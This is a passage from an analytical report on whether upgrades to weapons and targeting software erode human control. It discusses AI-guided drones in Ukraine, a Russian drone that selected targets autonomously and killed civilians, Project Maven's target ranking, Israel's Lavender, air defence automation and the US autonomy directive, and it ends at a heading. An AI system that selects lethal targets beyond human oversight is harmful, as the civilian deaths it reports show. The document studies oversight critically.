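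| Target suggestions | Pilot, usually from objects that software marks | As for lock-on | The attack continues once the pilot has chosen |
| Software that searches and attacks | Software, within limits people set | Launch, or loss of the link | The search and the attack continue |

Lock-on modules changed how jamming affects human control. Jamming an ordinary radio-controlled drone normally makes the attack fail. If the pilot has already locked a module on to a truck, the drone keeps flying toward it, and jamming only stops the pilot from calling off the attack.

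How long this lasts depends on the range of the lock. *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (Hubina, 2025) describes TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that takes over for the last 500 metres. At 120 kilometres per hour that takes 15 seconds, long enough for someone on foot to walk about 20 metres. CSIS describes a rival system that locks on from a kilometre away and can operate by itself for up to three kilometres. At the same speed that takes 90 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 125 metres and for a bus to drive into view.

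Another Ukrainian module, from TAF Drones, has automatic homing that "takes control when communication is lost", according to the company, as quoted in Kyiv Post. An enemy who jams the link therefore decides when the pilot's control ends.

But according to CSIS, Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. Even without the module, pilots often lost control of drones that entered that zone, so it would be wrong to compare these drones with one whose pilot can always see and steer. A drone that goes on to hit the truck its pilot chose carries out a human decision better than one that falls on whatever is below. The module may take away little control over those last few hundred metres, because pilots had little there to begin with.

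This argument depends on the drone staying locked on to its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. CSIS notes that Ukrainian users expected guided drones to land within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point. That accuracy may be good enough for hitting a tank in a field, but not one parked beside a house.

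### Hit rates and prices

CSIS puts the success rate at 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation and 10 to 20 per cent without it, and says that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. The Fourth Law makes a more modest claim for its own technology in Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine* (2026), saying that it makes missions two to four times as successful, which would raise a 15 per cent success rate to between 30 and 60 per cent. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches all hit. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, since a drone that hits 80 per cent of the time would still have about a one in nine chance of hitting ten times in a row.

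All these figures come from users, makers or small trials. They also measure success against the intended target, and none shows how often a guided drone hit something its pilot had not chosen.

The economic case is strong even at the lower end. CSIS puts the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning* puts the price of a complete drone with TFL-1 at $448. If a plain drone costs $400 and succeeds 15 per cent of the time, each success costs about $2,700. A module that adds 10 per cent to the price and doubles the success rate lowers this to about $1,500. According to CSIS, pilots can learn the automated modes in a day or less, so an army can use people who could never have flown the last stretch by hand, and who will therefore lack the skill to take over if the module fails.

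Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for larger drones that strike further behind the front. No reliable public figure exists for the share of Ukraine's drones that now have AI guidance.

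### From following a target to finding one

The Fourth Law planned to go well beyond lock-on. It described a five-stage road map to CSIS: guiding the last stretch, dropping a bomb automatically, recognising targets, navigating without GPS, and taking off and landing without a pilot. It hoped the first three together would let a pilot launch the drone, mark a point on a map and leave the rest to the software, in radio silence. Only target recognition concerns the choice of target. Each of the other stages could be seen as a flying aid, but together they remove the pilot who would have noticed a bad choice.

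Larger drones have already come close to this. The Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy, costs $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. According to Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026), Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in about three months, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. This does not show who chose the targets.

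In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps says the software can recognise and attack a target without an operator, but the unit's policy is that an operator makes the decision. If the officer is right, a commander could remove the operator by changing an order. This would not require an upgrade, so a review of upgrades would miss the change.

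This seems to conflict with the manufacturer's position. A source close to Perennial Autonomy told Janes (2026) that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. The source was discussing the smaller Bumblebee. Ukraine had received tens of thousands of these drones, and their operators choose from targets that the software identifies. The officer may have meant another of the unit's drones, or the officer and the source may mean different things by autonomous selection.

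Azov soldiers made two changes to their drones that affected human control. They extended the range from about 50 to 250 kilometres, which gave the drones far more territory to search. They also added satellite communications, which reconnected the drones to an operator who could watch and decide at the greater distance. The soldiers tested the longer-range drones for roughly a month and took them into combat in early 2026, a pace that raises the question of who legally reviews a weapon modified in the field.

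Ukraine has been more cautious with drones that fly deep into Russia. CSIS reported that analysts prepared a plan of 15 to 20 pages before a strike by the Lyutyi, which has hit many oil refineries, and that its final approach was still mainly manual in late 2024. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) says that Ukraine would not let such drones choose their own targets because they spend so long over cities and other civilian areas. By June 2026, the defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). People can still choose the refinery days before the strike, so the ban on autonomous selection may well have survived, but the last chance to abort seems to come earlier than it did.

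Ukraine may also have tried full autonomy much earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a drone developer's claim that in mid-2024 ten drones cut their communication links near Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim, and CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield in 2024. CSIS's interviewers could easily have missed a single test, but the only source for the claim is one person in the industry.

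Physical evidence supports a later Russian case. On 6 July 2026 a drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent it to that station, and software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks selected the target in the last part of the flight. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. Investigators examined wreckage from drones of this kind and found code listing the categories of objects to attack, but no antennas for remote control.

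Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That description needs some qualification, because people chose to attack the petrol station and are plainly responsible for that. But they let the software choose which object to hit, and without a link to the drone, nobody could have stopped it when it went wrong.

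### When does a link give control back?

A data link restores control only if it works when someone needs to decide, shows them enough to judge the target, and leaves time to act. The Tomahawk's link can do all this on a long flight to a fixed target. An FPV drone pilot's radio link often fails in the last few seconds before impact, when the pilot has the best view of the target.

Some drone makers have kept the pilot in control by replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone and leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable drones rose from about a fifth to 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard. The pilot can watch and steer until impact unless the cable breaks. An army facing jamming therefore does not have to let software steer the final approach, at least within the cable's range.

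The Hornet flies too far to be controlled through a cable. Forces News reports that it crosses the front line without transmitting, then contacts its operator once it is far behind Russian lines. The operator cannot control it on the way but can at the target, where control matters more.

Armies also have reasons besides jamming to automate drones. The Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare made up only about 10 per cent of Russian efforts against drones, and said that AI also helped operators to navigate, identify targets and launch several drones at once. Even with a perfect link to its drones, an army would still have these reasons to automate, and one operator would still have several drones to watch.

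A link can fail without any enemy action. In November 2026, Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) carried reports that new speed restrictions on Starshield, an American satellite service, had caused every Ukrainian mission using it to fail after three days, including missions to intercept Russian drones. When an operator controls a weapon through a satellite, that control can depend on a foreign company's settings, which tests of the weapon will not cover.

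A weapon's behaviour after losing its link therefore matters as much as whether it has one. A drone with no other guidance usually misses, while one that has locked on continues towards the target a person picked. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska's December brief. Russia attacked Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be* (Stanovych, 2026) reports a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, that electronic warfare can neither bring such drones down nor redirect them. Knocking one off course may save its intended target, but the drone will still hit something else in the city.

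## Can control shrink when only sensors and targeting software are upgraded?

Weapon crews usually attack targets that other people assign them, so human control over a strike can change even if the weapon stays the same. An aircraft may drop the same kind of bomb as it did ten years ago, but on a target found by new software. The best-documented case is Project Maven, which the US military began in 2017 to label objects in drone video. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, now combines intelligence from many sources, identifies possible targets and suggests which unit should strike them.

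### From labelled video to suggested strikes

Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven in April 2017 with the Department of Defense memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). According to Air University, its first task was to provide computer vision for analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. The U.S. Department of War reported that the early algorithms were designed to detect 38 classes of objects, mainly for the fight against Islamic State. Analysts saw the labels on the video and could check them against the same images. Defense Daily reported that the project had delivered the software to commands in Africa and the Middle East by May 2018.

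*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how Project Maven's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, wanted to connect intelligence analysts with the units that fire, and found a willing partner in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, soldiers and company engineers developed the Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles. They worked towards goals instead of fixed requirements, which is a nearly pure form of spiral development. The system came to draw on satellites and radar as well as drones, and to pass strike requests up the chain of command. A tool for watching video had become part of how artillery chooses targets, though nobody had bought a new weapon.

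CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the later additions. In November 2024 Palantir, the project's main contractor, announced that it would bring Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, to classified networks. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, users could then ask for lists of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. In March 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described how users could go from finding a target to ordering a strike on one screen, which had previously taken eight or nine separate systems.

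The number of users grew just as quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported plans for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. CSIS puts the figure at more than 20,000 in May 2025. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it was about 50,000 in January 2026 and had passed 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and Poland signed a contract for it in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

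The table gives the dates by which public sources describe each function. Some of the functions may be older.

| Date | What the software added | What a person decides | What the person can go by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Labels on drone video | Whether the label is right | The video itself |
| 2021–24 | Detections from satellites and radar, and digital requests for strikes | Whether the object is a lawful target, and whether to strike it | Marked images and a map of friendly forces |
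| From late 2024 | Ranked target lists, summaries and draft plans | Whether to accept or change the list or plan | Text that software drafted, and the sources behind it if there is time |
| By March 2026 | Suggested aircraft or weapons for each target | Which one to send | A comparison of time to strike, distance and fuel |

On the control profile, acquiring and analysing information have become much more automatic, while firing is no more automatic than before. An analyst who rejected a label in 2017 had seen everything the label referred to. An officer who accepts a ranked list of missile batteries relies on software to decide which batteries are on it, and would have to search for any that it left out.

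Some of the additions gave people more control. Maven can show the positions of friendly forces and civilians on the same map as the target, whereas analysts used to carry printouts between terminals. Probasco reports that soldiers in the exercises switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped, and that when changing weather made one algorithm worse, they worked with its developers to improve it. Patriot's crews waited years for fixes of this kind. The soldiers using Maven had reason to be wary, since in early tests it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's own analysts.

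### Who gets the time that software saves?

In an interview quoted by CSIS, Cukor said that before Maven, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Suppose that preparing one target took ten hours, including 18 minutes of analysis. If software cuts the collecting to one hour, staff can spend nine hours analysing the same target, or they can keep to 18 minutes per target and prepare seven targets in the same ten hours. The same upgrade increases human control in the first case and, at best, leaves it unchanged in the second.

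The Army seems to have leaned towards the second. According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 were presumably moving data around, so the Army probably lost some independent checks, but fewer than 1,980. Army leaders also hoped that units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions not to strike. If 20 people did this, each deciding alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

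These figures measure speed and staffing. No comparable public figures exist for mistaken targets, so 20 people with Maven may make fewer errors than 2,000 people without it.

### Iran, 2026

The largest known use of Maven began on 28 February 2026, when the United States attacked Iran in Operation Epic Fury. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That comparison is hard to check, and planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets long in advance. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, and the total after 38 days was 13,000. The pace fell from about 460 targets a day in the first 13 days to about 280 over the next 25. Officials credit Maven with helping, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance,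 according to Al-Monitor (2026).

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 with them (GZERO Media, 2026). An unnamed official in her book estimates the same increase, so the claim may rest on one person. If it is roughly right, Maven could process about 15 times as many targets as American forces struck on an average day, and something other than its capacity limited the number of strikes. Manson's impression is that commanders chose targets less carefully, although they could have used the spare capacity to take more care. It seems to her that the work behind each decision now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

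The amount of text gives some support to this. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the system's language models once handled about 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a day. Shared among 100,000 users, that is 200,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a long novel. Much of it was probably the same documents passing through repeatedly, but nobody can check that much text against its sources in a day.

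A fast targeting process can still act on an old error, as one strike on the first day shows. A US cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps apparently still showed it as part of one. It is unclear whether software put the school on a target list. Klare notes that officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error.

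An outdated map can also mislead staff who work slowly, so the strike is weak evidence against Maven. Still, US Central Command's version merged 179 sources of data in 2024, and merging does not correct a source that is wrong. It may also make the error harder to spot if a ten-year-old record looks the same on the screen as one from yesterday. An upgrade that displayed each record's age would give the officer more control with little loss of speed. Admiral Crowe proposed an equally modest display change after the Vincennes shoot-down.

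### Israel's targeting software

The facts are more disputed in Israel's case. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 per cent correct and then approved the program for wide use. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

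The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently. It does acknowledge another program, Habsora ("the Gospel"), which recommends targets to analysts.

If the officers are right and the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers also said that the number of names depended on how strictly the army defined a militant. A looser definition would put thousands more people at risk without changing any bomb, any aircraft or the formal rule that an officer approves each strike. The military's denial mostly concerns what the software does. The more important dispute is over how carefully officers checked, and outsiders cannot resolve it without records of individual approvals.

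### Software that the directive may not reach

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems does not cover unarmed platforms or any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system. An unarmed surveillance drone is outside the directive, and software like Maven can be too. If it is, an update that changes which vehicles the software marks, or how it ranks them, does not need a senior review, even if it affects every later strike. The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind whoever orders a strike, but they don't require anyone to compare the updated software with the previous version.

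It would be hard to say who should make the comparison. The Pentagon's intelligence office was first responsible for Maven. In 2022 the department split that responsibility, giving the computer vision to its mapping agency and the text functions to its AI office. In March 2026 it ordered the Maven Smart System to move entirely to the AI office. For about four years, then, one organisation managed the software that marked the targets and another managed the software that summarised the reports about them.

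Some changes do not look like upgrades. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In response, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products, and Anthropic challenged the order in court. Replacing the language model could change the plans that Maven suggests without changing its interface. Users can also make changes that a configuration control board may never hear about. Breaking Defense mentions tools that let people with little programming skill build their own applications and semi-autonomous AI agents.

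### Is the whole kill chain a weapon?

In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS proposes to close the gap by treating the whole chain from sensor to shooter as a weapon system. Under the directive, a system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets on its own, but the software that selects targets doesn't have to be inside the munition. Software that merges sensor data, assigns targets to drones and decides when they strike could therefore meet the test, and CSIS expects such software to work without an operator soon. A review of the drone alone would then miss the software that makes the decision. CSIS wants American forces to experiment with more autonomy, and sooner, while evaluating it properly.

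CSIS words the proposal in two ways that differ greatly in scope. Its formal definition covers any agent, in a munition or in software, that meets the directive's test. This excludes Maven as officials describe it, because a person orders each strike. But CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction".

That wording would cover almost all military software. CSET describes how similar software could plan the resupply of ammunition to artillery units, or shorten the 72-hour cycle in which staff schedule air missions. A program that allocates shells among batteries can lead to destruction, and so can a weather forecast. If senior officials had to approve every update to all this software, they would soon be signing without reading, and their review of actual weapons would probably get worse.

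The formal definition avoids this problem but not the other objection, that a person still approves each strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A Pentagon official likewise said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. On this view, Maven's role is advisory, like an intelligence officer's, so it is not a weapon.

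Requiring a person to approve each target is a good safeguard if that person has the time and evidence to disagree. Nadibaidze (2025), in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, defines human agency as the capacity to understand a system and foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that makes a difference. The paper warns against reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval". An officer with an "approve" button can act, but whether the officer understands why the target is on the list, or has time to think about it, depends on the earlier steps in the targeting process. No public source reports how often officers reject Maven's suggestions or how often they catch the wrong ones, though both figures would help a great deal in judging how much control officers have.

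A boundary between CSIS's two versions looks more workable. It could cover software that affects which targets people see or what they know about them, which would include Maven's labels and rankings but not the ammunition. British policy already requires a legal review of some targeting software. Just Security argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them, but concedes that weapons may become parts of a larger network and that definitions based on the individual weapon will then be harder to apply.

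Congress could also leave the definition alone and regulate decisions to use force. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that the text was written to adapt to new technology, and that a law making humans central to these decisions would do more good. The Senate's draft defence bill would partly do this by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgment. Because the rule covers planning, it would apply to Maven whether or not Maven was classed as a weapon. But the bill does not specify how much judgment is appropriate, so an officer with 72 seconds per target might still comply.

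## Does the pattern hold across many weapons?

Upgrades have changed human control in different ways from one weapon to another. Patriot crews came to depend on an automatic mode, while Tomahawk operators gained the power to change a missile's target in flight. Learning which is more typical requires comparing many weapons by the same method. The few researchers who have tried have had to rely mostly on brochures, press reports and official fact sheets.

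### Twenty-eight air defence systems

The main evidence for a general loss of control is the 2021 study by Bode and Watts, who thought the debate on autonomous weapons had neglected air defences. They catalogued 28 systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range "close-in" systems such as Phalanx, eleven are wider-area systems such as Patriot, and six are meant to stop ballistic missiles.

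Bode and Watts chose these systems to cover all three types, the countries that lead in autonomous weapons, and designs from the 1970s to the present. They also deliberately included two systems that campaigners had called unproblematic (Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome) and three involved in shooting down airliners (Aegis and the Russian Buk and Tor). American and Russian weapons make up 12 of the 28.

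Each entry lists the weapon's users, range, targets, upgrades and automated functions. Bode and Watts deliberately describe these functions in words rather than coding them, so successive versions have no scores to compare. An earlier dataset by the researcher Heather Roff coded 284 weapons for 18 capabilities and compared them over time, but its university had taken it offline by 2021.

Bode and Watts use two rough indicators instead of a score. One is response time, which is how long the weapon takes in automatic mode to engage a target after detecting it. The other is the number of targets it can track and engage at once. Five of the close-in systems reportedly respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. The developers of India's missile defence have said it is so automated that it may need people only to abort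 an interception.

Bode and Watts combine the catalogue with a close study of five failures, the loss of three airliners and the two aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003. They conclude that human control over air defences has become "meaningless" in two senses. First, control lacks significance. The operator has the formal power to refuse but cannot deliberate, because the weapon is too fast, its task is too complex or the demands on the operator are too great. Second, control has become less meaningful over time, as designers automated one task after another.

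Evidence that operators have little control over a weapon does not necessarily show that upgrades reduced their control. The first version of Phalanx already fired by itself, so its operator may have had very little control from the start and lost none through later upgrades.

The study is more convincing about the first sense. It argues that an operator who has seconds to approve a shot is in much the same position as one who has seconds to veto it. This slightly overstates the similarity, because if the operator doesn't respond in time, the weapon holds fire when approval is required and fires when only a veto can stop it. But the study is right that neither operator has time to think.

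For the second sense, the study relies heavily on the history of Patriot, and its catalogue includes upgrades that had the opposite effect. One added an infrared camera to Crotale, a French close-in system. The manufacturer says the camera lets operators tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which they could not do by radar.

### Loitering munitions and the SIPRI survey

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 loitering munitions in the same way. The selection again favours weapons that had seen combat, but includes some that never entered service, such as Britain's Fire Shadow. All 24 can navigate at least partly by themselves. Manufacturers or other sources describe at least eight as having software that recognises targets or objects. Fourteen can carry a warhead designed for use against people. Most manufacturers advertise that an operator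 approves each attack, and more than half of the munitions reportedly have a way to call off an attack.

Operators of these weapons have gained more control over individual attacks, at least on paper, while the limits on target type have loosened. The Harpy and other early designs attacked only radars, but some did so without an operator's approval. Since the early 2010s, companies have mostly developed smaller munitions for infantry and special forces. An operator is supposed to approve each attack, but soldiers can use these munitions against people and vehicles, including in towns.

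Bode and Watts give more weight to the loosening, and to uncertainty about where an attack will happen. Bode adds that the anti-personnel models in the catalogue can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so the exact target is unclear at launch. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, raises the same concern about newer autonomous weapons in general.

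The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, shows how little outsiders can verify. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used weapons such as the Kargu-2 against retreating fighters, and that these weapons were programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, responded that operators carry out its strikes. But before the UN report, STM had advertised both autonomous and manual modes. In later brochures, it claimed full autonomy only for navigation. Outsiders cannot tell whether STM changed the weapon or only the way it described it.

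The largest count, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers 381 military systems from 12 major arms-producing countries. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. The most common use of autonomy was movement, ahead of targeting. Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 could direct their own motion in some way, and most of those with autonomous navigation followed coordinates that an operator had entered. A growing number of autonomous functions is therefore poor evidence of shrinking control over force, because functions such as automatic landing don't take decisions about targets away from people.

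The SIPRI survey can't show whether control has eroded, because it describes weapons at a single point in time, April 2017. It leaves out cruise missiles, torpedoes and other guided munitions, which include many of the weapons whose upgrades changed how they find a target. It is also dated. It described machine learning as unlikely to reach deployed weapons soon unless engineers solved some hard problems, and Ukraine has since used thousands of AI-guided drones.

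### Does practice set the norm?

The 2021 study also argues, as Bode does, that the weapons that states already use shape how much human control they expect over new ones. Bode and Watts call the accepted level of control a norm, meaning a shared and often unwritten idea of what is appropriate. In the 2025 paper, Bode stresses that nobody intended the result.

Some of the best evidence comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty requiring meaningful human control. In 2020 it wrote that Iron Dome and Phalanx "seem to function within the bounds" of such control. Existing weapons may well have influenced its standard, since even the campaign accepts Phalanx, a gun that fires by itself. But the campaign also gave reasons for accepting these weapons: they operate within tight limits and in fairly controlled surroundings, they shoot at munitions instead of people, and someone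 can override them. A person who accepts Phalanx on these grounds can still reject a drone that hunts people in a town.

Since 1987, an American law has allowed ballistic missile defences to use lethal force only by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but nobody has defined an affirmative decision. According to Hawley, the Patriot psychologist, the requirement can amount to little more than having "a warm body" at the control station. If he is right, practice has largely determined what the law means.

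The claim would be easier to test if officials defended new weapons by pointing to old ones. The American delegation at the Geneva talks came close to this in 2020 when, as Watts reports, it noted that states had used autonomous functions in weapons for decades. This suggests that older weapons serve as precedents, although a government that openly cites a precedent is following it knowingly.

Practice has also become stricter at times. After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, a seven-year research project led to changes in the Aegis displays, and the Army later gave Patriot a function that requires consent to each shot. Bode and Watts acknowledge that accidents have led to some changes in how crews operate, but reply that no accident has made states reconsider whether to keep adding automation to air defences. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than that the accepted level of control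 keeps falling.

Bode's 2025 paper also proposes that governments spell out what the people who exercise control are there to do, such as correcting the machine's errors, acting as a fail-safe, slowing decisions down or making sure that someone is accountable. This would make the argument easier to settle, because an upgrade might help with one of these roles and hinder another.

### Automation or faster missiles?

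Bode and Watts acknowledge that their data are limited because many capabilities are secret, companies and governments use the word "autonomous" to mean different things, and the rules crews operate under are mostly unknown. They call their air defence entries indicative, not definite, and say they cannot know whether armed forces use the latent functions of loitering munitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is less careful. It presents a gradual erosion of human decision-making as an established effect of AI-driven warfare, and cites their work for the conclusion that weapons designed for human control may in practice operate autonomously.

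A more basic problem is that there is no agreed measure of control. Response time is a poor substitute because it measures how fast the weapon can act, not how long the operator has to decide. The example ship in the discussion of time budgets needed 20 seconds for tracking, identification and launch. An upgrade that cut this to six seconds, like the close-in systems in the catalogue, would shorten the response time but not necessarily the operator's time to decide.

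| Crew's time to decide | Slow missile (300 m/s) | Fast missile (900 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 57 seconds | 2 seconds |
| After the upgrade | 71 seconds | 16 seconds |

The shorter response time gives the crew 14 more seconds against either missile, if the weapon waits for their approval. But the enemy may buy the fast missile in the same years that the ship is upgraded. Someone who then compares the original ship facing the old missile with the upgraded ship facing the fast one will find that decision time fell from 57 seconds to 16 as automation increased, and may blame the automation.

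The history in the 2021 study is open to this reading. Bode and Watts date the weakening of control over air defences to the arrival of supersonic aircraft and better missiles, which gave crews less time and armed forces a reason to automate. They describe the demand for speed as a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is plausible in an arms race, since one side's faster missiles give the other side a reason to build faster defences, but it does not establish that automation left crews with less time. Designers also gave the operator a larger role when they adapted Phalanx for use against small boats, and the Harpy's successor for use against trucks and buildings, which also suggests that speed matters a great deal.

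None of this rescues control in the first sense. An operator with two seconds to decide cannot deliberate, whatever the cause.

The five cases are all failures, so they cannot show how often supervision works, and they include no comparison group with little automation. Bode and Watts suggest that the same problems explain the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. But a Soviet fighter pilot shot that airliner down, so people can evidently make this kind of mistake without an automated air defence system.

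### Can automation carry out human intent better?

Some officials and analysts think the erosion argument relies on the wrong measure of control. In their view, people control an attack to the extent that its result matches their decision, so a soldier who steers a rocket by hand and misses has less control than one who picks a target and lets software steer the rocket to it. According to Watts, the United States has argued in Geneva that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians and help to "effectuate" what commanders intend.

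*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing the idea of meaningful human control with meaningful human command. The paper says it is paradoxical to develop autonomous systems and then restrict their abilities so that an operator can directly oversee them. The paradox is less serious than it looks, because people often restrict the use of capable machines they still find worth having, such as fast cars in countries with speed limits.

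The best evidence for the American view concerns weapons that carry out a choice someone has already made. According to CSIS's figures, autonomous navigation makes Ukrainian attack drones several times as likely to succeed. Even if those figures are too high, an improvement of this size is hard to dismiss. SIPRI also cites a study that found drones had fewer accidents when software handled take-off and landing than when a remote pilot did.

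This evidence does not extend to choosing the target. The missile that destroyed the British Tornado by mistake in 2003 also flew accurately. Supporting the broader claim would require the rates of mistaken attacks with and without automated target selection under similar conditions, and no armed force seems to have published them. Bode objects that armed forces tend to consider only the effects of automation that they want. Sharing the work of thinking with software may also change what people notice and how long they deliberate, and thus what they intend.

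### Records that would separate erosion from change

Recent work has not closed the gap in the evidence. Nadibaidze (2025), in *Map of Practices*, reports on a project led by Bode that consulted 47 specialists, including soldiers, lawyers and engineers. They recommended monitoring systems continuously and maintaining feedback between users and developers after a system enters service. This is sensible advice on keeping control, but it does not measure how much control has been lost. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect subtle losses of control until they have given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of the problem and suggests studies that follow systems over time.

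Such studies would need the same three records for every version of a weapon.

| Record | Sign of erosion | Sign of mere change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's tasks | A check disappears and nothing replaces it | The check moves to another person or another step |
| Time to decide | It falls against the same threat | It falls only because the threat is faster |
| Override rate | Crews catch a smaller share of the machine's errors | Crews override less because the machine makes fewer errors |

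Override rates are the easiest of these to misread. Suppose the first version of a targeting aid makes 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and operators reject 15 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones. The override rate is 10 per cent, and operators catch 75 per cent of the errors. The next version makes only 6 errors in 200 recommendations, and the override rate falls to 3 per cent, or 6 rejections. If 5 of the 6 rejected recommendations were wrong, operators now catch 83 per cent of the errors. If only 1 was wrong, they catch 17 per cent and mostly reject correct recommendations. The override rate is the same in both cases, so it is of little use unless someone also records which recommendations were wrong.

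Errors may never be discovered in combat, but instructors running a simulator know about them because they plant them. They can also test the old and new versions against the same missiles, with crews of similar experience, to separate the effect of the upgrade from the effect of faster missiles.

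## Would the US autonomy directive catch a series of small changes?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, would catch some series of small changes and miss others. When an upgrade makes a weapon autonomous, senior officials must review it unless an exemption applies, and the exemptions are wide enough to cover a gun like Phalanx. Once they approve a weapon, its developers must compare later versions with the approved one, which captures the combined effect of small changes. A weapon that has always been exempt has no approved version to compare with, so it can change a great deal before senior officials review it.

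### What the senior officials check

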